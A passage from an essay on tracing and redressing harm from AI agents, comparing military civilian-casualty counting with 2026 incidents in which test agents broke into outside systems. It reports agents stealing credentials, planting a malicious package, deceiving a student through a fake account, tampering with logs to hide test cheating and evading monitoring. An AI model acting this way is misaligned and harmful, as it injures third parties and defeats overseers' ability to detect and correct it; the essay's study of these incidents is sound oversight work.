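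LawAI cites aviation as a precedent for a "safe harbor" that would protect companies from sanctions when they report incidents. It also suggests a milder version, in which the European AI Office would treat companies that report all their incidents as acting in good faith. The EU's Code of Practice already provides that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. To make reporting easier, Arnold and Llerena would let companies send a simple notice during an emergency and add details later. They would also allow some reports to be anonymous or combined.

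The objection is that this protection for the company harms the victim. Suppose the billing firm reported that its access key had been too broad. That report would be the clinic's best evidence of negligence, and a rule that kept it out of court would make the clinic prove the same fact from logs it does not have. If reporting instead made the firm immune from lawsuits, the clinic would lose its $65,000 claim.

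Whether protecting companies that report incidents helps victims depends on how many victims would otherwise learn the cause. In an invented example, agents harm 100 clinics, each of which loses $65,000. Without any protection, ten clinics learn the cause and eight recover their losses, for a total of $520,000. If the law keeps reports out of court but makes companies tell the clinics, 60 learn the cause and 30 recover a total of $1.95 million. If reporting gives companies immunity, 90 clinics learn the cause but none can recover anything. The numbers are guesses, but they illustrate how a limited protection could help victims as a group even though it hurts those who would have found out anyway.

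The example only works if someone tells the clinics. Under a confidential system such as California's, a victim would give up evidence in return for a report they never see. A fairer arrangement would protect companies from regulatory fines for prompt reports, and perhaps keep the report itself out of court. The original logs would remain available to anyone who sued, and a company that failed to tell the victim would lose the protection. (This goes beyond what LawAI proposes. Its recommendations for California include confidential alerts to developers with the same vulnerability, but no notice to the person harmed.)

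Some conduct probably deserves more than a report. Slabe argues that better reporting can reveal what happened but cannot mark it as wrongful. He proposes a criminal offence for companies whose AI systems cause serious harm, with a defence for those that can prove they took reasonable precautions. The offence would make honest reporting riskier, because prosecutors could use a company's report to help show that its system caused the harm. Air accident rules address the same problem partly by leaving criminal investigation to other authorities.

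### What the clinic and its patients would receive

Neither the clinic nor its patients would receive any money under these laws, and probably no information either. Under SB 53, the $65,000 loss is far too small to count as catastrophic. The agent used a valid access key to do a job badly, so it did not deceive its developer. The patient who was treated too late did suffer bodily injury, and someone could argue that the developer had lost control of its model. But an agent that makes a mistake with access its deployer gave it is a weak example of lost control. The RAISE Act and SB 315 would give the same result because they use the same definition. New York's shorter deadline would make no difference, since nobody would have to report the incident.

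The EU AI Act offers slightly more, at least in principle. It covers events that indirectly lead to serious harm to someone's health, so the patient's injury could make the deletion a serious incident if the model was on the EU market and powerful enough. The loss of the clinic's records probably would not count, since they are not physical property. But the developer would have to learn about the patient before reporting the incident. The clinic might tell the billing firm, which might tell the developer, but the clinic may not know that the developer exists. Even if a report reached the AI Office, the Act would not require anyone to pass it on to the patient.

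The federal proposals would change little here. If the billing firm followed the voluntary standards under the Stop Rogue AI Act, its logs would make the deletion much easier to trace once someone asked. The AI Kill Switch Act is poorly suited to a mistake that has already ended. LawAI's wider definition for California might also exclude the clinic's case, because the agent neither circumvented its developer's controls nor carried out a cyberattack.

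A reporting law written for the clinic would look more like a data-breach law, though this is an extrapolation. It would apply to deployers as well as developers, and the billing firm would have to tell both a public body and the organisations whose records its agent had deleted. The public body could not investigate every $65,000 loss in depth, but it could compare reports and notice that 30 apparently faulty disks had all failed just after the same kind of agent logged in. The clinic would get the firm's name and the time of the deletion, and would send the 300 patients a short explanation. For the patient who was treated too late, a doctor could use the time of the deletion to work out how many days of treatment the patient had missed because of it.

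## Whether armed forces have counted the harm they cause

A duty to report harm is useful only if somebody finds the harm first. With AI agents, the company that has to look for harm is usually one that may have caused it. Armed forces have long experience of looking for harm they caused themselves, and the American record is unusually easy to check because a reporter sued for the files.

Armed forces have a poor record of counting the harm they cause. American forces failed to count many of the civilians they killed, and the dangers of the battlefield only partly explain why. But some evidence suggests that counting casualties helped to reduce them when commanders acted on the results.

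### How many deaths the official counts missed

*Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (Khan, 2021), a New York Times investigation, compared the military's assessments of airstrikes in Iraq and Syria with evidence from the strike sites. Khan obtained 1,311 of at least 2,866 credibility assessments, covering strikes between September 2014 and January 2018. Assessors had accepted 216 of the 1,311 casualty reports, about one in six. Between late 2016 and June 2021, the newspaper visited the sites of 60 accepted incidents and about three dozen others that assessors had rejected or not yet decided. In 35 of the accepted cases, it found the exact point of impact and people who had been there. It then checked the casualties against death certificates, identity cards and hospital records.

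About 37 percent of the accepted reports came from journalists or non-governmental organisations that had already investigated on the ground. In those cases the official death tolls roughly matched theirs, perhaps because assessors adopted the outside figures. In the other accepted cases, the newspaper's count was nearly double the military's. The military identified children among the dead or injured in 27 percent of accepted cases, while the newspaper found them in 62 percent of the cases it examined on the ground. At 40 percent of the sites, survivors had significant disabilities, which the military did not track.

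The gap was sometimes much larger. In July 2016 American forces bombed Tokhar, a hamlet in northern Syria, and reported killing 85 fighters. A full military investigation concluded that between seven and 24 civilians might have died among the fighters. Villagers told Khan that about 200 people had been sheltering in four houses at the edge of the hamlet. She documented the names of the dead house by house and counted more than 120 deaths.

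These sites are probably not representative, since reporters could count the dead only where they could reach the place and find witnesses. Doubling the campaign's official total of 1,417 deaths would therefore not give a reliable figure. It would also leave out every death in the cases that assessors wrongly rejected.

Groups that monitor a whole campaign report a wider gap. Airwars, a group based in the United Kingdom, collects local news and social media reports of civilian harm. *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (McNerney, Tarini and colleagues, 2022), a RAND study that Congress required, compared official and outside estimates for 2019. In Syria, the United States counted 21 civilian deaths from its operations, while outside estimates that drew on Airwars' data ranged from 490 to 1,118, at least 23 times as many. In Afghanistan, it counted 108, while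 the United Nations counted 559, about five times as many.

Outside groups can make mistakes too, but their mistakes would have to be extremely common to explain a 23-fold difference. These groups do not have the military's strike records, so they may blame American forces for somebody else's bomb, and a rumour can spread through several local news sites before anyone checks it.

The military's own data suggest which deaths it misses. In 2018 the Joint Staff, which supports the most senior American officers, reviewed 191 accepted incidents from the campaign against Islamic State (ISIS). Military sources had identified all but 23 of them. Yet outside reports accounted for 58 percent of the civilian casualties that the Department of Defense identified from 2015 to 2017. McNerney and colleagues explain that the military is fairly good at noticing a person hit in the open or in a vehicle. It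 is much worse at noticing a family inside a building, where a single strike can kill many more people. (Outsiders supplied 12 percent of accepted incidents in the Joint Staff's data and 37 percent in Khan's, possibly because the two used different sets of cases.)

### Why assessors missed them

*"Mistakes" in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) uses the files that Khan had obtained to explain these failures, so it does not independently confirm her findings. Hathaway and Khan also acknowledge that the files cover one campaign over a limited period. But two studies that used other evidence found similar weaknesses. McNerney and colleagues interviewed more than 80 people, including officials, soldiers and aid workers, and read unpublished military assessments. They finished their research in February 2021, before Khan's article appeared. *In Search of Answers*, a 2020 study by the Center for Civilians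 in Conflict and Columbia Law School, analysed 228 military investigations of incidents in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria between 2002 and 2015, and included interviews with officers, officials and members of civil society groups.

Investigators rarely visited the site of a strike or interviewed civilians. In Khan's 1,311 assessments, they visited the site once and interviewed witnesses or survivors twice. These assessments were meant to be quick, but full investigations often had the same weakness. The Intercept (2020) reports that investigators inspected the site in only 16 percent of the cases in the Columbia study. According to an opinion article in Common Dreams, the study also found that investigators interviewed American military witnesses but almost totally ignored civilians. The military had chosen to investigate all of these cases, so the figures for other cases were presumably worse.

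Assessors relied mainly on video from aircraft. Crews filmed a strike to check whether it had destroyed the target and then moved on, so the footage often lasted only seconds or minutes. That is too short to show rescuers pulling people from a collapsed house, especially if they waited in case of a second strike. In January 2017, a strike in the Zerai neighbourhood of Mosul killed 16 civilians. Assessors watched 82 seconds of footage, saw no civilian casualties and rejected the report. The Pentagon acknowledged the deaths in September 2020, after years of questions from the newspaper. An analyst who recorded strikes told Khan that superior officers often told camera operators to look elsewhere when they knew they had hit a bad target.

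Aerial video that shows no civilian casualties is weak evidence that there were none. McNerney and colleagues cite a study of operations in Afghanistan in 2010, in which assessments based on aerial video missed civilian casualties in 19 of 21 cases where ground investigators later found them. Suppose that assessors receive 105 reports of civilian harm and that other evidence makes each one 60 percent likely to be true, so that 63 are true and 42 are false. If video misses harm at the rate found in the study, it will show none in 57 of the true cases and none in the 42 false ones. Of those 99 reports, 57 are true, so the video lowers the probability that a report is true only from 60 percent to 58 percent.

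An assessor who applied the official test, "more likely than not", should therefore accept all 99. But McNerney and colleagues found that assessors often rejected a report because the video showed no casualties, particularly when the strike had hit a building. They were in effect requiring positive proof from the military's own cameras. The example depends on a small sample from one country, but video would have to be far more reliable than this before footage that shows no casualties could justify rejecting an otherwise convincing report.

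Assessors never reviewed video for most of the reports they rejected. They closed about a quarter of them because the report lacked details such as a specific location, and more than half because they could not match the report to a strike, since their logs showed either no strikes in the area or too many possible matches. Rejecting reports for this reason is reasonable only if the logs are complete, and one officer wrote in a file that the strike log "is not accurate and shouldn't be used to identify strikes". People sometimes typed strikes into the logs by hand. When the military replaced the system that stored its video, an official had to fly to another country to collect a copy of the old database.

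The families of the dead bore the consequences of these gaps. In February 2017 an airstrike hit homes in the Al Shifa neighbourhood of Mosul. Assessors rejected one report of the attack because they found no strike there, but after receiving a separate report they accepted that it had killed ten civilians. In another case, an officer checked a report of a strike on a funeral by searching the logs for strikes on the nearest cemetery. But the mourners had gathered at a family's home, as was customary, and a picture from the scene showed the entrance to a house. Khan found that 11 people had died.

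New evidence did not always persuade the coalition to accept a report of civilian deaths. The newspaper gave the military the exact location of a home in Mosul where a strike had killed three civilians. American air force specialists found a strike within about 30 metres of it, but the coalition rejected the report in 2020, saying it had taken no action in the area.

Assessors also depended on the people whose actions they were judging. In many cases the unit that carried out a strike also assessed the harm. One special operations unit used a single paragraph to dismiss a report of as many as nine deaths near Raqqa, saying it had reviewed its strikes and found no evidence of civilian casualties. Assessors from outside the unit still needed its cooperation. After a strike in Mosul in February 2017, one officer received only a few seconds of footage. He asked repeatedly for the rest, which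 showed civilians caught in the blast, and wrote that without it he would have found the evidence insufficient.

Closed units can hide much worse conduct. Hathaway and Khan point to a four-year Australian inquiry, which found that 25 current or former members of the armed forces had unlawfully killed 39 people in Afghanistan. The abuses went undetected for years. The case shows the limits of a system in which outsiders see only what a unit chooses to send them. It is weak evidence of how often ordinary units miss honest mistakes, because it involved deliberate killing and silence.

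Finally, the military seldom compared cases. Its assessment forms had no boxes for the causes of an error, so nobody could easily count them. In 2015 an American aircraft attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The military investigated the attack in detail but did not consider earlier incidents, so it failed to recognise that many of the causes were familiar from them. Lawyers usually held the finished investigations, and soldiers told McNerney and colleagues that they rarely saw the results, even for incidents they had taken part in. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser, tried to analyse a collection of files like Khan's for the Joint Staff's 2018 review. He told Khan that almost all of his findings had been cut.

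An investigation that looks only for lawbreaking will also miss many causes of civilian harm. Margulies, in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, gives the example of a unit that has poor video because somebody mismanaged equipment supplies. An officer who relies on that video to plan an attack may act lawfully, but civilians may die because of a mistake the armed forces could have prevented.

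### Whether counting reduced harm in Afghanistan

The best evidence for tracking harm comes from Afghanistan. Rising civilian casualties began to threaten the whole campaign there, and American and allied forces carried out a series of reviews between 2009 and 2012. Analysts collected investigations and other military reports, looked for recurring causes, and passed their findings to commanders, who changed how their forces operated. McNerney and colleagues write that this approach reduced both the number and the rate of civilian casualties. The fall in the rate is stronger evidence, since the number could have fallen just because there were fewer operations.

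The RAND study does not give the size of either reduction, and its claim rests on an earlier military study, Lewis's *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013). Lewis also co-wrote the RAND study, and he had helped to write a military study of civilian casualties in Afghanistan in 2010. His involvement gave him access that few outsiders had, but it also means that the RAND study and the 2013 study are not independent evidence of success.

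Other changes could also explain the reduction. General McChrystal's emphasis on protecting civilians from 2009 might have saved lives even if nobody had analysed past cases. The United States also sent more troops that year, which changed where and how it fought. And the forces being assessed supplied much of the data. Better tracking should have made the recorded figures rise, though, because analysts would have found deaths they previously missed, so a fall would be fairly good evidence that fewer civilians were dying.

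In the later campaign in Iraq and Syria, the casualty rate rose sharply over a few years, and the Joint Staff's review found no targeted effort to monitor or reverse the trend. This is consistent with the idea that tracking helps reduce casualties, but it doesn't prove it, because the fighting had moved into crowded cities such as Mosul and Raqqa, where casualties would probably have risen anyway.

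Tracking harm probably helped in Afghanistan, though the evidence doesn't show by how much. It could only have helped because commanders used it. In Iraq and Syria, the military assessed reports one at a time and published regular totals, but it recorded further reviews, recommendations or lessons in only a quarter of the files Khan examined.

### What 2,000 cases revealed

Comparing cases can reveal causes that are hard to see in a single case. Researchers at CNA, an American research organisation, have analysed more than 2,000 incidents of civilian harm from the past two decades. Lewis and colleagues describe four kinds of recurring failure.

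Often somebody knew a detail that would have stopped the attack, but it did not reach the person making the decision. Forces also knew much less about civilians than about the enemy. In some of Khan's files, officials assumed that people would leave their homes when they heard aircraft, but neighbours often gathered in one house for safety, so a building that looked quiet from the air could be the most crowded in the village.

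False assumptions were another common cause. In 2016 a special operations team near Raqqa saw white bags in a compound and took them for explosives. It attacked a truck that had left the compound, mistook reflections from a nearby building for a second explosion, and treated this as confirmation. Analysts later concluded that the compound was probably a cotton gin. Another false assumption, according to Lewis and colleagues, is that the Department of Defense knows about civilian harm whenever it happens.

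Finally, the military failed to consider safer options. In more than half of the incidents it accepted in Khan's files, someone entered the target area after the weapon was fired. Officials often called these deaths unavoidable, although the military could see that they kept happening, and a wider camera view or a second aircraft might have prevented some of them.

Even a large collection of cases is limited by how well armed forces detect the harm they cause. Misidentification, in which forces mistake a civilian for a fighter, appeared in 4 percent of the Pentagon's cases. At the sites that Khan's newspaper visited, it was a major factor in 17 percent of incidents and accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries. The difference makes sense, because a unit that believes it killed a fighter has no reason to report a dead civilian. Undercounting therefore also distorts what an armed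 force learns, since the mistakes nobody noticed are the most likely to be missing from its records.

Lewis and colleagues also doubt that an armed force could assess every incident separately in a very large war. They recommend estimating civilian harm across an area or a whole operation. Such estimates could show commanders where their tactics were going wrong, but they would usually not be enough for redress, because they could not establish whether an American bomb had destroyed a particular family's house.

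### Which failures depend on war

Captain Bill Urban, a spokesman for U.S. Central Command, told Khan that investigators in hostile territory may be unable to visit a site or interview people there. He also said that differences from outside counts did not diminish the military's sincerity. Access was clearly a problem in some cases. In an interview with Lewis for PBS's *Systemic shortfalls obscure true civilian cost of U.S. airstrikes against ISIS*, Nick Schifrin recalled that American troops in Afghanistan in 2008 and 2009 went to the scene, sealed it off and investigated. In Iraq and Syria, the military had far fewer troops to send and was short of aircraft that could film the aftermath.

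Wartime conditions also explain much of the harm itself. A separate RAND study of the battle for Raqqa found that the main causes of civilian casualties were conditions on the ground and a lack of good intelligence, according to Military Times' *Pentagon policies don't do enough to prevent harm to civilians* (2022). RAND did not accuse the coalition of violating the law of war. But a force can have a good explanation for civilian deaths and still fail to count them.

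Danger is a much weaker excuse for not talking to witnesses, because journalists and others repeatedly offered to put assessors in touch with them. In March 2017 American forces bombed a school near Raqqa where displaced families were living, and assessors rejected reports of civilian deaths. Human Rights Watch and a United Nations commission interviewed local people, including victims' relatives. The military changed its decision after Human Rights Watch passed on what it had learned. The military deserves credit for reconsidering, but its assessors could have obtained the evidence themselves by asking local people.

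The military could also investigate thoroughly when its leaders wanted answers. After a strike in Mosul killed 101 civilians sheltering in a building, investigators inspected the site twice while the battle for the city continued. A coalition official said that in another case, a team of ten reconstructed three days of strikes to find out whether a coalition bomb had hit a particular building. No force could investigate every report this thoroughly, but these cases suggest that the military's priorities, as well as the danger, limited its usual investigations.

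Several of the failures have little to do with war, such as losing video, failing to reopen a case after new evidence arrived, and letting a unit clear itself in one paragraph. The 2023 Instruction's rules on who may review a case and when to reopen it address some of these problems. The assessments and investigations in these studies predate the Instruction, so they cannot show whether the new rules work.

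Self-assessment can work better than this, even in the same armed forces. RAND's *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (2022) points out that the US Air Force investigates safety problems thoroughly, without punishing people, and immediately uses the results to prepare for later missions. But investigations of civilian harm carry a suggestion of wrongdoing, and some have led to recommendations to discipline the people involved. The air force probably also has a stronger reason to find the cause of an aircraft crash, because it loses its own equipment and perhaps its own crew, while it may lose nothing it would notice when a bomb kills a family in Mosul.

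The billing firm in the clinic example is closer to the second situation, since the clinic bears the loss. The firm can't use war as an excuse, because its staff could telephone the receptionist. But they could still search an incomplete log, find no deletion and wrongly tell the clinic that no agent was involved. To avoid that mistake, they would need to know how often their logs miss deletions, which they could measure by having an agent delete some test records and checking whether the logs showed it.

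## Whether AI companies find and disclose the harm their agents cause

AI companies have an advantage over armed forces in finding harm, because an agent usually leaves a written record of its actions that the company can search months later. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic searched such records and found break-ins that their staff had missed at the time. But both searches began only after a victim, Hugging Face, announced an attack on its systems. The two companies have since told many of the affected organisations, though each still decides how thoroughly to search and how much to publish.

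### The Hugging Face attack from the victims' side

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the part of Hugging Face's systems that processes datasets. They were looking for answers to OpenAI's test. According to a technical report OpenAI published in August, the agents ran code on 41 of the server processes there and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained a limited amount of internal data and some credentials (passwords or similar keys).

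Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its monitoring system, which uses a language model to separate real threats from routine noise, flagged it, and staff closed the way in and rebuilt the affected machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack by an AI agent whose owner the company could not identify. OpenAI took several more days to connect the attack to its own agent.

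| July 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 | Agents break into its production systems | Does not notice the attack |
| 16 | Announces the attack and says it has told law enforcement | |
| 17 | | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 | | Receives an alert about unusual activity inside its own research systems |
| 20 | Confirms that it has already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI found | Finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and tells Hugging Face that its agents were probably involved |
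| 21 | | Announces that its models carried out the attack |

On 17 July, OpenAI was still approaching Hugging Face as a possible victim of an attack that OpenAI's own agents had carried out. The alert two days later concerned what agents were doing inside OpenAI that day, not the attack. Without it, OpenAI might have taken much longer to discover that its agents were responsible. Hugging Face might eventually have traced the attack on its own, since its investigation had found the address of an OpenAI server.

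In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the attack. It also wrote that its security team had discovered the activity "internally", which could suggest that the two companies found the attack independently and at about the same time.

OpenAI had earlier chances to notice that something was wrong. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unexpected activity by agents in the same evaluation, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July responders took an internal service offline after finding that agents had taken control of it, but cyber evaluations resumed two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

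Some of these signs involved Hugging Face. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reports that the agents hijacked user accounts there as early as May. OpenAI's technical report confirms that on 26 May agents used Hugging Face users' access tokens, which were already exposed online. OpenAI has found no evidence linking this to the July attack.

The July attack also affected people who had nothing to do with OpenAI's test. One agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them with other agents. Agents also entered four accounts on four other services, using two of them to support the attack and only reading the contents of the other two. On 28 July OpenAI said it would keep notifying the owners of such services. It did not mention the account holders, who would presumably depend on each service to pass the news on.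 (Hugging Face had already advised all its users to replace their access tokens.)

Even identifying the victim could be difficult. In *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, Forlini (2026) reports that Reuters first named the cloud company Modal Labs as another victim. Hugging Face then updated its account to clarify that agents had got into an application run by one of Modal's customers, not Modal's own systems. Like the clinic, that customer had no obvious reason to suspect OpenAI.

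OpenAI then widened its search to other training and testing. By late September it had notified dozens of third parties, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). It started with cases in which agents might have bypassed security controls, made a service unavailable or otherwise harmed a website. OpenAI also found what it calls "agent spam", material that agents post on other people's sites and that somebody then has to clean up. By 2 October it had alerted more than 100 organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). Some of the activity dated from May, so an organisation could have waited four months or more to hear about it.

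### What the search cost, and what Hugging Face received

By early August, OpenAI had searched more than 7 billion logs and used 3 million hours on GPUs, the chips that run AI models. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) reports expert estimates that this computing was worth $4 million to $15 million, and calls $7 million a safe guess. OpenAI may have diverted the computing from its research instead of paying extra for it. The review later grew to about 50 petabytes of data (*OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity*, Free Press Journal, 2026).

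A small company, such as the billing firm in the clinic example, could probably afford such a search. Searching 7 billion logs for $7 million works out to about a tenth of a cent per log, so a firm with a million logs might pay roughly $1,000. This estimate is crude because logs vary in length and the firm would also need someone to check the results.

OpenAI gave Hugging Face mostly technical help. The two companies investigated the attack together, and OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's published account of it. OpenAI also admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives security teams access to its models with fewer restrictions. Hugging Face needed such access because, when it first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, their safety filters blocked much of the work, and it had to use an open-weight model on its own computers instead.

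OpenAI's July statement and its updates contain no apology and no mention of payment. Hugging Face had itself apologized to its users for any disruption. Constantin reported that Hugging Face wanted $100 million of computing from OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, nonetheless strongly believed that there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

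### The break-ins at Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic began checking its tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. By 24 July, staff had found six runs in which Claude had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest incident happened in April.

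Six runs in 141,006 is one in 23,501. Someone who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4 percent chance of finding any of the six, so occasional spot checks would almost certainly have missed all six.

In the most serious case, Claude obtained credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of an organisation's data. In another, it published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran in about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's systems. In the third, it scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

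Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed anything, and by 30 July it was working with them on repairs while still trying to contact the third. This is good evidence for harm tracking, because a company that waited for complaints would have heard nothing from either. Anthropic also told the operators of the site where Claude had published the package. In its account, Anthropic does not say whether anyone contacted the owners of the other 14 systems that ran the package. Some of these may have been automated scanners that suffered no damage, but their owners could judge that better if they knew what had happened.

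Less is known about Meta's case. The Information, a technology news site, reported in early August that a Meta model had broken into another company's systems during a test. Meta confirmed the break-in to Osmonbekov for *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (2026) and promised a full account once it had the facts. OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) adds that the incident also involved changes to the victim's systems. The victim remained unnamed.

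On 7 August, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester asked Meta when it had first detected the activity and when it had notified the affected organisations. Her letter (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026) also asked whether Meta had a standard process for notifying and helping victims and whether it had followed that process, and gave the company a month to answer. Meta had evidently not answered these questions in its initial disclosure, so it is hard to say whether Meta, its testing partner or the victim noticed first.

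Katie Moussouris, whose company helps others manage software vulnerabilities, told Osmonbekov that she was "taken aback by how long it took" the companies to detect such behaviour. She also criticised them for not monitoring their agents in real time. Anthropic acknowledges that real-time monitoring would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

### The student who argued with an agent

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in July. It ran hacking exercises 122 times with seven models and deliberately gave the agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. Agents running Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and one agent took most of those. The other two came from a single run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

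In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to myNetwork, a real open-source project. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* gives the targets' account. Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student in Texas, warned the project's maintainer about the code. The agent altered the code, argued with Demir in the public discussion and used a second fake account to support its case. Demir, who did not realise he was arguing with an AI agent, began to doubt his conclusion. He then ran the code in an isolated environment and confirmed that it was malicious, and the maintainer rejected it.

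Unusual data transfers set off an alarm on 28 July at AISI, the government institute whose job is to find dangerous behaviour in AI, and staff stopped every run within an hour. Demir must have objected before the agent stopped, since it was still answering him, and probably before the alarm. So an outsider seems to have recognised the attack before AISI, which was running the agent.

AISI disclosed the incident a week later. It worked with GitHub, which hosts the project, to remove what the agent left behind and notify the users involved. SC Media lists Demir and the maintainer among the people AISI contacted. Neither account mentions compensation.

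AISI says it has found no evidence of resulting real-world harm, which seems right if harm means damaged systems. But the agent sent the maintainer deceptive emails, and a student had to defend his correct judgment against two fake people. A record that counts only damaged systems omits both, much as the military's definition of harm excludes inconvenience.

### What California says OpenAI withheld

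OpenAI may know about more incidents than it has described publicly. California Attorney General Rob Bonta says in his lawsuit that OpenAI acknowledged losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details about all the incidents it knew of. He alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. He also lists kinds of victims that had received less attention, including informational websites and foreign government databases holding sensitive health information.

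OpenAI disputes this account. In a statement quoted by Smalley, it describes "an extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem and says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office. It points to its published reports, the notices it sent to affected organisations, and a new framework for disclosing misaligned behaviour. These are substantial disclosures, and Bonta's description of them as self-serving seems a little harsh, but a company can report thoroughly on one incident and still disclose very little about 80 others.

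The 80 losses of control are also hard to compare with the more than 100 organisations that OpenAI notified, because one loss of control might have affected twenty organisations or none, and some of the notices may have concerned agent spam. A list of the organisations each incident affected would settle the matter. OpenAI has a fair reason not to publish one, because naming an organisation with an unrepaired weakness could attract other attackers. That is a much weaker reason to withhold the details from a state investigator, who can keep them confidential.

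### METR's 44 incidents

The testing organisation METR has tried to collect cases across companies, and its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR assembled the list for a review covering February and March 2026, before the Hugging Face attack. METR scores each case on how far the agent exceeded its permitted scope and how much it did to avoid detection. In 25 cases, the agent both exceeded its scope and used deception.

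METR found 18 of the incidents in its own tests and 24 in public documents, and companies shared the other two anonymously. Of the 24 public cases, 21 came from the system cards Anthropic publishes about its new models, and three came from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic's large share mostly reflects how much it publishes, so using the list to rank companies would penalize the one that disclosed most.

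The list is also selective. METR judged more than 100 solutions in its own tests to be cheating but included only those that seemed most interesting after a quick review. It left out tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. The figure of 44 is therefore a poor measure of how often agents misbehave, and an even worse measure of how often they harm third parties. The clinic's case probably wouldn't qualify for the list, because the billing firm's agent made a mistake while trying to do what its user had asked.

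According to METR, none of the agents took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase evidence from their logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case on the list. However, an agent that successfully hid its actions would probably not be on the list. METR warns that companies may have missed or not reported much more severe incidents.

### What the public databases count

Public databases cover a wider range of AI harm. The AI Incident Database groups reports of the same event under one numbered incident. AIAAIC, an independent repository, also relies largely on published accounts. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that draws on news coverage. The monitor uses AI to summarise each case and explain why it counts as an incident.

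The incident numbers in the AI Incident Database cannot be used to total the harm caused by agents, because they cover AI of every kind and do not show how much happened in each incident. The AISI test is a single incident, number 1633, although it involved 19 actions in ten runs. A database that treated OpenAI's whole review the same way would list more than 100 affected organisations as one entry.

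Details in the OECD monitor can also be wrong. Anthropic developed the model in the AISI case and AISI was testing it, but the AI-generated summary in OECD's *Student Uncovers Rogue AI Attempting GitHub Supply-Chain Attack* (2026) names a British government lab as the developer. A victim who relied on the summary would not learn that Anthropic was involved. The entry also states that the agent caused harm, although AISI says it found no evidence of real-world harm.

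Databases built on press reports capture harm better when it happens in public. Incident 1373 in the AI Incident Database concerns a coding agent that allegedly published accusations against a volunteer who maintains Matplotlib, a widely used software library. It has six reports, and the AISI test has four. In both cases, reporters could read much of what happened on public web pages.

The clinic's empty diary is a private loss of $65,000, and the clinic may think a disk failed. Even if it learned the truth, it might not want patients to read that it had lost their appointments. The organisations that OpenAI notified are also unlikely to be listed separately, because OpenAI published anonymised summaries of what its agents had done.

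### Better records than the military's, but similar blind spots

Armed forces often rejected reports of civilian deaths because they had only seconds of video or an incomplete list of strikes. The AI companies had far better evidence. Anthropic could go back to tests from April and find all three incidents within two days. OpenAI could compare the credentials in its agents' files with those that Hugging Face had replaced. This is much more reliable than matching a family's description of a bombed house with a hand-typed list of strikes.

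AI companies may need these records more than armed forces do, because the victims may not notice the harm. Two of the organisations that Claude broke into did not know that anything had happened to them, whereas a family knows when a bomb has destroyed its home, even if it does not know whose bomb it was. If a company does not search its own records in such a case, it may have no outside report to assess.

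But a company also has to suspect harm before it will look for it. Anthropic and its testing partner believed the test machines had no internet access, so they had no reason to look for victims outside. Their mistake both caused the harm and kept it out of the records. The same happened when the military mistook civilians for fighters.

Agents may also tamper with logs. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs or message logs to hide that they had cheated on a test. Many of these attempts were easy to spot because the models described them in their written reasoning. Tampering would be harder for a company to detect if the agent did not write down what it was doing.

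AI companies choose what to search and what to publish about their agents, much as the military usually judged its own strikes. The companies have been somewhat more willing than the military to involve outsiders. METR and Redwood Research examined the behaviour of OpenAI's models, and Anthropic and AISI both planned reviews with METR. These reviews can improve the account of an incident a company has already found but are less likely to reveal one it has missed.

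The reviews at OpenAI and Anthropic also covered training and testing, where the developer runs the agent and holds most of the records. They would not have found the harm to the clinic, because the billing firm's agent was doing ordinary work for a customer when it deleted the appointments with a valid access key. Even if the reviews had included that session, a search for agents that had escaped onto the internet or used stolen credentials would have missed it.

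## What must be recorded to trace harm to an agent

To get anything from the companies involved, the clinic needs evidence that connects its empty diary to an agent, and the agent to somebody who can pay. Amends, liability, no-fault compensation and incident reporting all depend on this evidence. Most of it exists when the deletion happens, but it is spread across several companies, and some may be gone within a month.

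### From the empty diary to the billing firm

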